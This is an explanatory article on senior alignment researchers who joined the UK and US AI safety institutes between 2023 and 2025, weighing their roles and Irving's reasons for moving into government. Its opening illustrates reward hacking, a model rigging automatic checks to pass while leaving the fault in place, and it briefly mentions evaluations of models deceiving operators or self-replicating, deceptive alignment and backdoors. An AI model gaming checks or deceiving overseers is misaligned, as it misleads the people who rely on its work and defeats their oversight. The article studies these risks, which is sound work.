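# Senior alignment researchers in government AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2025

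## What is an AI safety institute, and what does a senior alignment researcher do?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises officials. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded one in 2023. Both governments recruited some of their staff from alignment research, a small technical field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Between 2023 and 2025 a handful of the field's leading figures, above all Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, left or cut back their research posts to join the institutes, which existed mainly to work on problems other than alignment.

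### Alignment research and capability testing

Suppose a company trains a model to repair faulty software. Engineers don't have time to read every repair, so the company rewards the model whenever the repaired program passes a set of automatic checks. The model can earn the reward by fixing the fault, or by writing code that recognises the checks and returns the expected answers while leaving the fault in place. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so the model may well learn to cheat the checks. This would happen because the company rewarded passed checks rather than working software, not because the model lacked skill.

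An alignment researcher works on that gap. She might train a second model to look for flaws in each repair and point the engineer to the suspicious line. To test whether this helps, she could plant known faults in a few hundred programs and compare how many bad repairs the engineer catches with and without the second model. If the catch rate goes up, the company has a better signal to train on. The problem is harder when repairs become too long or too strange for any engineer to judge, even with help. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for humans to check directly. Irving and Christiano both worked on it before they entered government.

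An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator measures the model without changing it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one example, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the testing company Scale AI built with the US institute and released in October 2026. These are realistic questions, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models tended to answer even after identifying a question as possibly dual-use, and how readily they answered did not track the balance of risk and benefit as the researchers had expected.

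These are the company's own figures, and accuracy on written questions only roughly indicates how much the models would help a novice in a laboratory. Still, the accuracy figure is a clear example of capability testing, because it gives officials some idea of what the models know. The finding that models flag a question and then answer it anyway is closer to alignment, since it concerns how models use what they know. But DualChem only records that behaviour, and others have to work out how to change it.

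A model's capability can also be completely unrelated to its alignment. A model that does exactly what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants to make a nerve agent and the model is able to help, while a badly misaligned model may be too weak to hurt anyone.

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model by an outside body before the developer releases it, while the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a US press release of May 2026, developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. They do this because a model that refuses every question about pathogens will appear to lack knowledge of them, and a determined user may later find a way around the refusals.

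### What the two institutes were for

The British body began as a taskforce in the summer of 2023. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that somebody neutral had to do the testing, since otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the institute that succeeded the taskforce, added that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

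That paper set the institute the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced systems, to drive foundational safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The early evaluations were to cover four areas:

- capabilities that could help someone cause harm, for instance in cybercrime, biology or chemistry;
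- effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs;
- the strength of a system's safeguards;
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or replicating without permission.

According to the paper, the institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for decisions about release.

In this plan, the UK government left room for alignment research but did not ask for it. The government accepted that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's capabilities and could not by themselves make AI safe, so it also wanted foundational research. It said the institute would concentrate on research that universities and companies could not do or were not doing. Yet the founding paper's examples of "novel approaches to safer AI systems" included studying the effects of synthetic training data, reducing the filter bubbles that personalised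 assistants create, and finding responsible ways to release open-source models. None of these resembles the alignment problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor.

The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, now lists alignment among the research areas on its website. Under that heading it asks how reliably AI systems behave as intended "and how can we improve this?" Measuring that reliability requires evaluation, while improving it requires alignment research. The institute also lists control, by which it means overseeing AI systems that may be somewhat misaligned, and it keeps both areas separate from its work on cyber misuse.

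The American institute has a narrower remit. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's official page in late 2026, lists its duties. They include acting as industry's main point of contact in government, helping to write voluntary standards, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The institute must focus on "demonstrable risks", and the page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation that would burden American firms. The list does not include alignment. The closest duty is searching adversaries' systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour. These duties were set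 after a change of administration, so they are a poor guide to what the institute's first recruits expected to do.

Both bodies have changed names more than once:

- 7 September 2023: the British taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 26 October 2023: the Prime Minister announces the AI Safety Institute, the Taskforce's permanent successor. On 2 November the technology secretary, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, tells the House of Lords that the government is publishing its functions and scope that day.
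- 2023: the Biden administration establishes the US AI Safety Institute.
- 14 February 2025: the British body becomes the AI Security Institute, a change that the UK government (2025) announces at the Munich Security Conference.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns the American body into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, as NIST (2025) explains, stays within NIST.
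- By 12 October 2026: CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name that appears that day in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The British renaming came with a change of scope. The minister's letter to Parliament ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, although biased outputs had been among the founding priorities, and the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse. The American centre's work changed less than the way officials described it. Lutnick presented the 2025 change as a break with regulation in the name of national security, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* judged that the centre's core function had stayed largely the same. Tom's Hardware's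 *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) covers a presidential order telling agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", which probably explains the centre's latest name.

The Taskforce was functionally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), though its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to both the Prime Minister and the department's Secretary of State. The institute's own website lists DSIT as its current department, but the AI Security Institute page on GOV.UK placed it in the Cabinet Office in June 2026. CAISI remains part of the Commerce Department, although its officials had begun reporting informally to the White House by November 2026, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story.

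Both institutes test models by agreement with the companies. The British institute said in its third progress report, about eight months after the Taskforce started work, that it had begun pre-deployment testing. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the British institute at the same time. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but Tom's Hardware noted that Congress had passed no law giving the centre permanent standing. A body that relies on voluntary access has to persuade companies that its tests are worth the trouble, and the technical reputation of its staff presumably helps.

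### What a senior researcher supplies

In this history, a senior alignment researcher is someone who had led an alignment team or originated an alignment research agenda before joining government. A research agenda is a connected set of problems and proposed methods that several researchers pursue over years. Christiano easily qualifies. When the Frontier AI Taskforce put him on its advisory board in 2023, it introduced him as a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center who had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. The definition excludes gifted engineers who had only carried out other people's alignment ideas, and eminent machine learning professors who worked on other topics. It is crude, but it picks out the people whose departure could plausibly matter to a whole field.

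A senior alignment researcher produces, among other things, proofs, experiments, methods and software. The visible signs of this work are papers and results, which are easy to count but also easy to misread. A paper often appears many months after the work behind it, so a researcher can seem productive for some time after leaving research. A government scientist with no recent papers may also have been very busy, because the American agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

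Mentorship is harder to see. It includes helping a newcomer find a first problem of the right size, reading drafts, and warning that an approach has already failed. The main evidence is the people a researcher has supervised (students, team members, junior co-authors) and what they went on to do, though much useful advice does not show up there. Moving into government does not end mentorship, but it changes who receives it, since the institute has its own junior staff.

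Another part of the work is agenda leadership, which means choosing which problems a group or a field works on, and defending and revising that choice in public. In the software example, somebody first had to argue that a reward which can be gamed is a general problem and will get worse as models improve. Somebody also had to propose the second model as a remedy, break the proposal into pieces that a doctoral student could start on, and say so openly if the experiments went badly. The sign of success is that other people take up the problems, especially people who never worked for the person who posed them. A published agenda can stay in use for years after its author stops attending to it, and during that time there may be nobody with the authority to declare part of it a dead end.

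A researcher can contribute more in one of these ways while contributing less in another. The AI Security Institute has more than £15 million to give out in research grants, and a researcher who helps decide where such money goes could publish less than before but influence what far more people work on.

### Gains and losses need a counterfactual

Comparing a researcher's record before and after a move to a government institute can mislead us about what is lost by the move. In an invented example, Maria leads an alignment team at an AI company and publishes four papers a year. She then spends two years at a government institute, where she publishes one paper a year and builds a new test for dangerous biological knowledge. The before-and-after comparison would show a loss of six papers to the field and a gain of one test for the government.

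But Maria's company had already decided to shift her team towards product work, which would have left her time for only two papers a year, and the institute had another good candidate, who would have built much the same test nine months later. If Maria had stayed, she would have published four papers over the two years. She published two in government, so the field lost two papers. The government got the test nine months earlier, plus whatever made her version better than the other candidate's. Both the loss and the gain are smaller than they first appeared, although Maria's own work is the same. Different circumstances could just as easily have made them larger. If the company had been about to double her team, for example, the loss might have exceeded six papers.

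The counterfactual is what would probably have happened if the researcher had not taken the government post, and both the gain and the loss have to be measured against it. Nobody can observe it, so the evidence is indirect: what the researcher had planned, what happened to colleagues who stayed behind, and who else was available for the job. This evidence also becomes weaker over time. The researcher's plans and her employer's budget can inform a guess about what she would have done in the following year, but there is very little evidence for a guess about her fifth year.

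## Which senior researchers joined, and in what roles?

Three researchers who meet the definition of a senior alignment researcher worked for the British and American institutes between 2023 and 2025: Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and David Krueger. Irving and Christiano stayed for years, while Krueger stayed for about six months. The other prominent recruits came from machine learning, cognitive science, AI ethics or AI governance.

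Official announcements tend to blur these differences, and a reader who relied on their descriptions would overcount the alignment researchers. In the British institute's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) called Irving an "AGI safety pioneer" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do). Hogarth also called Jade Leung, who had worked on regulation at OpenAI, a "safety protocols pioneer".

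In the table, the starting dates for Christiano's British role and for Gal, Summerfield, Chowdhury and Bengio are the dates the government announced the roles. Some may have started earlier or later.

| Person | Previous post | Government role | Status | Dates of service | Senior alignment researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Head of the Scalable Alignment Team, Google DeepMind | Research Director, later Chief Scientist, UK institute | Full-time, then adviser | April 2024 to 2026, advising afterwards | Yes |
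| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Member of the UK advisory board | Advisory | From September 2023 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Head of ARC | Head of AI safety, later technical lead, US institute | Probably full-time | April 2024 to at least June 2025 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Technical lead, US institute | Technical adviser, US institute | Part-time by 2026 | Still serving in September 2026 | Yes |
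| David Krueger | Assistant Professor, Cambridge | Consultant on the UK research programme | Consultative | About August 2023 to about February 2024 | Yes, narrowly |
| Yarin Gal | Associate Professor, Oxford | Research Director, UK institute | Alongside his Oxford post | From September 2023 | No |
| Chris Summerfield | Professor of Cognitive Neuroscience, Oxford | Research Director for societal impacts, UK institute | Unspecified | From February 2024 | No |
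| Jade Leung | Head of AGI governance work, OpenAI | Governance expert, then Chief Technology Officer, UK institute | Probably full-time | From October 2023 | No |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Chief executive, Humane Intelligence | Research Director, UK institute | Alongside other projects | October 2023 to about February 2024 | No |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal | Member of the UK advisory board, chair of the international scientific report | Advisory | From September 2023 | No, but borderline |
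| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Doctoral student | Policy adviser and founding member, UK institute | Full-time | April 2023 to August 2024 | No |

### Irving and Christiano

Irving would meet the test on either criterion alone. He originated debate, a research agenda in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge under rules designed so that honest argument wins. He had also led OpenAI's Reflection Team, which worked on AGI safety and language model alignment, and DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. Before that, he co-led N2Formal, a Google Brain group that trained neural networks to prove theorems.

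When Hogarth was first hiring in July 2023, one potential recruit told him that he might get some good people but would probably never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". The story suggests that people in the field saw Irving as an example of the kind of researcher who does not go into government, though Hogarth told it in a document advertising jobs and had reason to pick a flattering one.

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023, Hogarth announced his appointment on 5 February 2024, and Irving started in April. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he spent the months in between on family travel, wandering around London and formalising interval arithmetic (calculating with ranges of numbers). Any loss to DeepMind dates from December, but the government had a working Research Director only from April. He might well have taken a similar break between any two jobs, so I would not count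 those months as a loss caused by his move to government.

Christiano was just as clearly a senior alignment researcher. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. While there, he helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded ARC, a nonprofit for theoretical alignment research, and launched a project to test companies' models from outside, which later became the separate organisation METR. So unlike most theorists, he had already built a testing project close to what the institutes wanted.

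His first government role began in September 2023, when he became one of seven initial members of the Taskforce's advisory board, alongside the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and a practising family doctor. In October he was one of eight outside experts who commented on the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. The paper carries a notice that it does not represent the reviewers' views. Neither role required him to leave ARC, and both probably took little of his time.

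The American job was a change of career for Paul Christiano. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named him Head of AI Safety. He was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities of national security concern, and to give guidance on testing and on reducing risks. His official staff page, NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), dates from 17 April 2024.

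The press release named seven leaders, and Christiano was the only alignment researcher among them. Elizabeth Kelly was the director and Elham Tabassi was the chief technology officer. Christiano joined with Adam Russell, a social anthropologist who had run research programmes for the defence and intelligence agencies; Rob Reich, a political scientist on leave from Stanford; Mark Latonero, who had worked on AI policy at the White House; and Mara Quintero Campbell, an experienced Commerce Department manager.

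The end of his full-time service is harder to date. Christiano describes himself on his website as a former technical lead of both the US AI Safety Institute and CAISI. The institute was renamed CAISI only in June 2025, so he must still have been technical lead then. He then became a technical adviser. His profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, gives him that title and says he "previously ran" ARC, so he apparently became an adviser before he returned to running ARC in 2026. By then he was working for CAISI one day a week, and he remained an adviser when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

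### Krueger's six months

Krueger was an assistant professor in Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning lab, where he led a research group on deep learning and AI alignment. On 7 September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that he would work with it while it scoped its research programme in the eight weeks before the Bletchley summit. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described the role as consultative, and the government gave no sign that he would be leaving Cambridge.

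The Frontier AI Taskforce had to decide what its researchers, most of whom had arrived within the previous 11 weeks, should study. By the end of October it had settled on ten-minute demonstrations for the first day of the summit, in four areas: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Loss of control is the area closest to Krueger's research. The Taskforce was also working on it with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it has learned to appear aligned. Krueger may have helped choose these subjects, but Hogarth's reports do not credit him with any particular demonstration or partnership.

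He stayed for about three months after the summit. In the progress report of 5 February 2024, Hogarth thanked him for "a brilliant six months" of helping to set up the institute and said he was returning to academic work and advocacy around AI safety. His role had been announced only five months earlier, so either he had started in August or Hogarth was rounding up.

Krueger passes the seniority test, because a professor who runs a research group chooses its problems and is responsible for them. That judgment depends on what counts as an alignment team, since his group also worked on deep learning more generally. He is also not identified with one method, as Irving is with debate. Including him adds little to the loss to alignment research, because he was away for half a year at most and had a research group to go back to.

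After Krueger left, nobody in the British institute's announced research leadership qualified as a senior alignment researcher for roughly two months, just as the institute was beginning to test companies' models before release. The report that thanked him also announced Irving, but Irving did not start until April.

### The recruits from neighbouring fields

Yarin Gal was the Taskforce's first research director. He led the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group and kept his associate professorship when he joined. The Taskforce recruited him as a leader in machine learning, and he had not led an alignment team. He was still a research director in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

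The institute hired Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist who began collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up, to lead its work on societal impacts. Hogarth wrote that Summerfield had been "thinking about these problems for a long time", but that falls well short of having led an alignment agenda.

Leung is the hardest of the full-time recruits to exclude, because she was a governance specialist who worked close to alignment researchers. At OpenAI she led work on AGI governance, including safety protocols for upcoming generations of models. Such a protocol might require a company to show that its model is under control before releasing it. That would create demand for alignment research, but someone else would still have to find a method that meets the requirement. Her other subjects there were regulation and international governance, and her doctoral thesis was also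 on AI governance.

Her later career shows why the test should not be treated as a measure of importance. She joined in October 2023 and was Chief Technology Officer by the following May. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that she became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August, apparently of 2025. She may have had more influence on the British government than any of the alignment researchers. But she left governance work at OpenAI, so the alignment field lost less by her move than by theirs.

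Rumman Chowdhury was associated with the institute for about 14 weeks. She had led the machine learning ethics team at Twitter and then co-founded Humane Intelligence. In 2023 she led efforts for a very large exercise at the DEFCON hacker conference in which members of the public tried to make generative AI systems misbehave. The Taskforce announced her on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. She was to develop its work on safety infrastructure and on evaluating AI's effects on society.

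On 5 February 2024 Hogarth wrote that the institute and Chowdhury had agreed to find other ways of collaborating, "in part" so that she could continue with her other projects. He gave no other reason. Her title is slightly unclear, because Hogarth recalled announcing her as a research director in October, but his October progress report does not use the title. Hogarth announced Summerfield's appointment to lead the societal impacts work in the same report as her departure, so Summerfield probably took over much of what she had been recruited to do. Chowdhury's expertise was in social harms and public testing, and she does not meet the test either.

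Yoshua Bengio is a different kind of borderline case. He was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of the research institute Mila, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning. He joined the Taskforce's advisory board with Christiano and reviewed the same discussion paper. He also chaired the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey of the evidence on AI risk. The British institute supplied the report's secretariat, and 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations sent representatives to its advisory panel. The panel first met around the end of January 2024, and the interim report came out that May.

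Bengio is not counted here as a senior alignment researcher because seniority is judged by what a person had led before joining, and in 2023 his reputation rested on making neural networks work. His government roles were also advisory, and he kept his posts in Montréal. Counting him would raise the number of recruits without a comparable rise in what the field gave up. One could still object to leaving him out, since he had far higher scientific standing than most people who would qualify, and his report probably reached more governments than any paper on alignment.

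### Junior recruits and other countries

Nitarshan Rajkumar joined before any of them, pausing his doctorate to enter the department in April 2023. When Hogarth arrived in June, Rajkumar was its only frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. He helped to create both the institute and the summit. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported his departure in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser. The two years include time at the department's predecessor and do not quite fit the April 2023 start. He was very influential for a doctoral student, but he had not led a research agenda.

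Xander Davies's seniority comes from his job leading the British institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses in their safeguards. He was 25 when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described his work, so he was about 22 when the Taskforce began.

Other early recruits, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce, had worked at large companies such as Microsoft and DeepMind, or at smaller safety organisations such as Redwood Research. Some of these organisations do alignment research, so the government was hiring junior people from the field as well as its leaders. The institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May, though its progress reports do not give the number who had worked on alignment. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, joined on secondment to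 develop social evaluations.

The total of three covers only the British and American institutes. Anyone who met the test and joined a similar public body in Canada, the European Union, Japan or Singapore would add to it. Canada was still planning its institute in May 2024, when the Canadian and British governments agreed a partnership that was meant to open routes for secondments between the two bodies. The agreement is not evidence that a senior alignment researcher moved.

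### Three people out of how many?

According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the equivalent of about 300 full-time researchers worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Technical AI safety includes alignment as well as other work, such as making models resistant to malicious users. The post gives no figure for 2024, when Irving and Christiano started their jobs, but applying its 21% annual growth rate gives roughly 440 people counting forward from 2022, or 500 counting back from 2025. Three people would be around 0.6% of the field.

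These numbers are rough estimates. The author listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made "an intuitive guess" of each one's headcount. Readers pointed out errors in both directions. One noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. Another thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where the dataset had 30. A third observed that the author's revisions to past years' counts had all been upward, and suggested that the current count might be too low by 50 to 100%. If so, there were perhaps 700 to 1,000 people in the field in 2024, and the three made up 0.3 to 0.4% of it.

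But a headcount gives Irving the same weight as a research engineer in his first job, so it is a poor guide to what the field stood to lose. A fairer comparison would be with the people who led teams or research agendas. Nobody seems to have counted them, but their number can be roughly estimated from the number of organisations. The same post lists 67 active technical organisations in 2025 and a growth rate of 24% a year, which implies about 54 in 2024. If each had exactly one person who met the test, the three would have been between 5 and 6% of the field's leaders. The true share could be higher, because many of those organisations worked on problems other than alignment, or lower, because a large company might have had several people who qualified.

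## Why did they go, and do their reasons hold up?

Of the three senior alignment researchers who joined the institutes, only Irving has publicly argued for his decision at any length. He meant the argument to apply to others too, and thinks more safety researchers should join. Krueger explained why he wanted governments involved in AI safety, but not why he took the job. Christiano does not appear to have given any public reasons.

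### Irving's case in 2024

Irving, in *Why I joined AISI*, an essay that the AI Security Institute published on 3 October 2024, wrote that direct technical work on safety was still critically important. He expected it to produce good solutions "given sufficient time", but he doubted that there would be enough time. His argument has three premises:

1. Safety research is progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. Every existing approach still has conceptual or experimental milestones to reach before anyone can rely on it with confidence.
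2. Governments can help companies to coordinate on safer choices. Most people at the companies mean well, but market forces constantly push them to put speed ahead of caution.
3. All safety work is short of people, but technical work close to policy is even shorter, especially of senior researchers.

Irving concluded that more safety researchers should move towards policy "on the margin", although it would be bad if they all did.

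Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety work inside a company makes AI safer, but it also speeds up AI progress. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Irving thought the arguments for doing this work anyway were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". At the institute, he was relieved to be doing work he was confident was good overall.

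He wrote the essay six months into the job, as a recruitment piece for his employer's website, so he may have come up with his reasons afterwards. But he was already making the point about coordination when the government announced his appointment in February 2024. UKTN (2024) quoted him as saying that companies, government and civil society had to be able to coordinate, and that this required "deep capability within government". He also says that he consulted a lot of people before deciding, and that all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He doesn't say who they were or how many had a stake in his decision, which weakens this as evidence.

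### Does slow progress argue for leaving research?

The history of debate, Irving's own speciality, supports his claim that progress is slow. At OpenAI, Irving hired the researcher Beth Barnes, who tested the idea on people. Her debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules, then got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the judge had no good reason to believe that. In 2026, Irving told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that there was still no good solution.

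He also remains pessimistic about the methods companies use now. The Cognitive Revolution host's summary of another interview, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, includes Irving's warning that current techniques probably won't be highly reliable and might all fail at once for the same reasons. Both interviews record Irving's judgement, so they don't independently confirm the premise. But most people who disagree with him think current methods will keep working as models improve, and few of them would claim that anyone has proved it.

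Slow progress could equally be a reason to stay. If alignment research is slow because too few good people do it, every departure makes it slower. TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024) quotes Irving as reasoning that "in the absence of sufficient progress, I need to work on coordination instead". This follows only if he could do more by gaining time for other researchers than by using that time to do research himself.

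A rough calculation shows when that would be true. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes a fixed amount of research, so what matters is the field's speed multiplied by the time it has, and that the field has five years and 500 equally productive researchers, about its size in 2024. If one of them leaves, the field slows by 0.2%, and the others need about four extra days to make up the difference. If the person who leaves is instead a leader responsible for 2% of all progress, the others need more than five extra weeks.

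Governments could provide the time through a temporary pause. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving imagined one lasting at least a few months, just before a company trains a very dangerous model. If an average researcher went into government and made a three-month pause five percentage points more likely, he would gain the field about four and a half days on average, slightly more than enough to make up for his absence. The leader would have to make the pause about 40 points more likely to make up for his, which is a lot to expect of any one adviser.

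Research doesn't add up like this, since a single idea can be worth years of routine work. The calculation also leaves out a point in Irving's favour, that even finished research might go unused unless governments put some pressure on all the companies. He expects that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, perhaps by a factor of two to ten. A company in a close race would find it very hard to adopt such a method. Still, the calculation shows that the case for leaving is much weaker for people who account for a large share of the field's progress, and Irving was probably one of them.

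His unease about company research makes leaving look better, because giving up research that also speeds up AI is a smaller loss. But he didn't claim that the harm outweighs the benefit. Government testing has some of the same problem. When the institute breaks a model's safeguards and the company repairs them, the company can release the model with more confidence, and perhaps sooner.

### Could governments act on the advice?

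In 2024 the British government had few ways to make companies act on advanced AI. TIME reported that September that companies had made only voluntary, non-binding commitments to let the institute see models before release. Parliament had passed no new law on advanced AI. The AI Security Institute explained in May that the government was sharing early ideas through white papers instead, because premature or overly broad regulation could damage innovation. An adviser who found a model dangerous could tell ministers and the company, but would then have to rely on persuasion.

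Persuasion had some effect. Irving told TIME that the prospect of regulation put appropriate pressure on companies and had already led many of them to cooperate. This pressure probably works only while companies believe that regulation might come.

Irving did get to use his technical knowledge. In *Reflections on AISI* he recalls being asked, in his first few days, to check the technical details in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, which companies made at the AI summit in May 2024. He also joined the British delegation to the summit. The wording of a voluntary agreement matters because a company can easily comply with a vague one without changing what it does. But this one example of access doesn't show that any company made a safer decision as a result.

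Governments can also influence each other, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that some listen only to other governments. The institute would present its own research together with work by independent testers such as METR or Apollo Research, and officials abroad took this more seriously than if the testers had approached them directly. An adviser in London could therefore have some effect in other countries, including ones where more of the leading companies are based.

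Getting companies to slow down is the harder kind of coordination. In 2026, Irving said the right time to do it was "now", or some time in the past. He thought that agreement among fewer than ten people, including the heads of the companies and a few national leaders, might be enough, but he was much less sure that it would happen. He also writes that the range of safe actions open to governments seemed to shrink after he joined and then, recently, to expand enormously. So his premise was a reasonable bet about what governments could do, though in 2024 there was much less evidence about what they would choose to do.

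### How far does "at the margin" stretch?

The claim that government was short of senior researchers holds up well. One sign is the gap of about two months between Krueger's departure and Irving's arrival. Irving also said in 2026 that the institute still found it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior ones. When he was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if evaluations were already covered. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. He took this as a sign that there was plenty to do, and it also suggests that nobody there had yet set a research agenda beyond evaluations.

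Irving's argument about who should fill the shortage depends on diminishing returns. The companies already have many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than in a government or a nonprofit. He told 80,000 Hours that many of those researchers were wrong to stay where they were. He said it would probably be bad if they all left, but that nobody has to make that decision for the whole group.

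Irving's argument is convincing for someone on a large team working on a problem the company cares about. If she leaves, her colleagues cover most of her work, and the company can hire a replacement. The argument is less convincing for people who lead research agendas, who are also the people government most lacks. If there were only about 54 of them in 2024, ten departures would remove nearly a fifth, a much larger share than among researchers in general.

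Irving replies that researchers tend to see themselves as a "special snowflake", the only person pursuing a particular agenda, and so exaggerate what would be lost if they left. He suggests that they "blur" this picture, since a safety researcher also has broad knowledge that is useful to governments, and the company will probably take over some of their work.

There is a good deal of truth in this, as few people can judge their own importance impartially. But whether a company continues a departing researcher's work depends on whether it wants that work done. Irving says that companies do hardly any theoretical alignment research and pursue a fairly narrow range of safety strategies. If he is right, a company will readily replace someone who works on those strategies but may not replace someone who works on others. The reply is also less relevant to someone who runs a small nonprofit, which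 may have no larger team to take over their work.

Governments also get diminishing returns from hiring senior alignment researchers. The first one in an institute can tell officials things that nobody else there knows, while the fifth will often repeat what the other four have said. The British institute had none in its research leadership when Irving arrived, so his own move was easier to justify than a general recommendation that people like him should follow. He could also go back to research if the move didn't work out, although two years away from a research agenda sets it back even if the researcher returns.

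### The 2026 revision

Irving changed his mind about part of this. In *Reflections on AISI* he writes that he had seen leaving DeepMind as setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed then that most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, which had greater scale and deeper access to the most advanced models.

"This was a bad take!" he now writes. With his "AI lab blinders on", he had greatly underestimated how much room there was for independent research. He says some work does go most smoothly inside a company, such as full-scale reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a large model by rewarding it for good results, and work that needs complete access to the internal workings of the most advanced models. But he thinks he was wrong to assume that this was the important research. In his view, the companies' natural advantages,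 their cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink" have confined their safety teams to a narrow set of strategies, which may not be enough, and independent organisations might find the strategies that work.

The revision makes joining government look like less of a sacrifice than the original argument did. In 2024 Irving described a choice between a company's technical safety team and technical work for policy. If good alignment research can be done outside the companies, a government institute can do some of it, and a researcher who joins doesn't have to give it all up. He writes that the institute sometimes does good work because it is part of the government, and sometimes simply because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people.

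Second, the revision strengthens the case for nonprofits as an alternative to government. Irving argued in his 2024 essay that the institute was a better place to work than a company. But if independent research is valuable, a researcher leaving a company could also start or join a nonprofit, and he did not show in that essay that government would be the better choice. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he names "a government or a nonprofit" as places where a company researcher would add more. His argument is now broader, and is mainly against so many safety researchers working for the same few companies.

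This also makes it harder to judge what Irving would have done otherwise. The obvious alternatives were staying at DeepMind or moving to another company, but if he had already held his 2026 view in 2023, he might have founded an alignment nonprofit then, as he has since. Compared with founding a nonprofit, joining government may have delayed some of his research, even if he did more of it there than he would have at DeepMind.

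He says his reasons for joining still hold: safety research is too slow, coordination has too few resources, and governments have a huge role in it. He told 80,000 Hours that the institute brought him closer to national security officials, policymakers and other governments than he could get at OpenAI or DeepMind. A nonprofit would also struggle to match this. He left because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States, not because he had lost faith in government, and he is still encouraging other senior people to apply for his old job.

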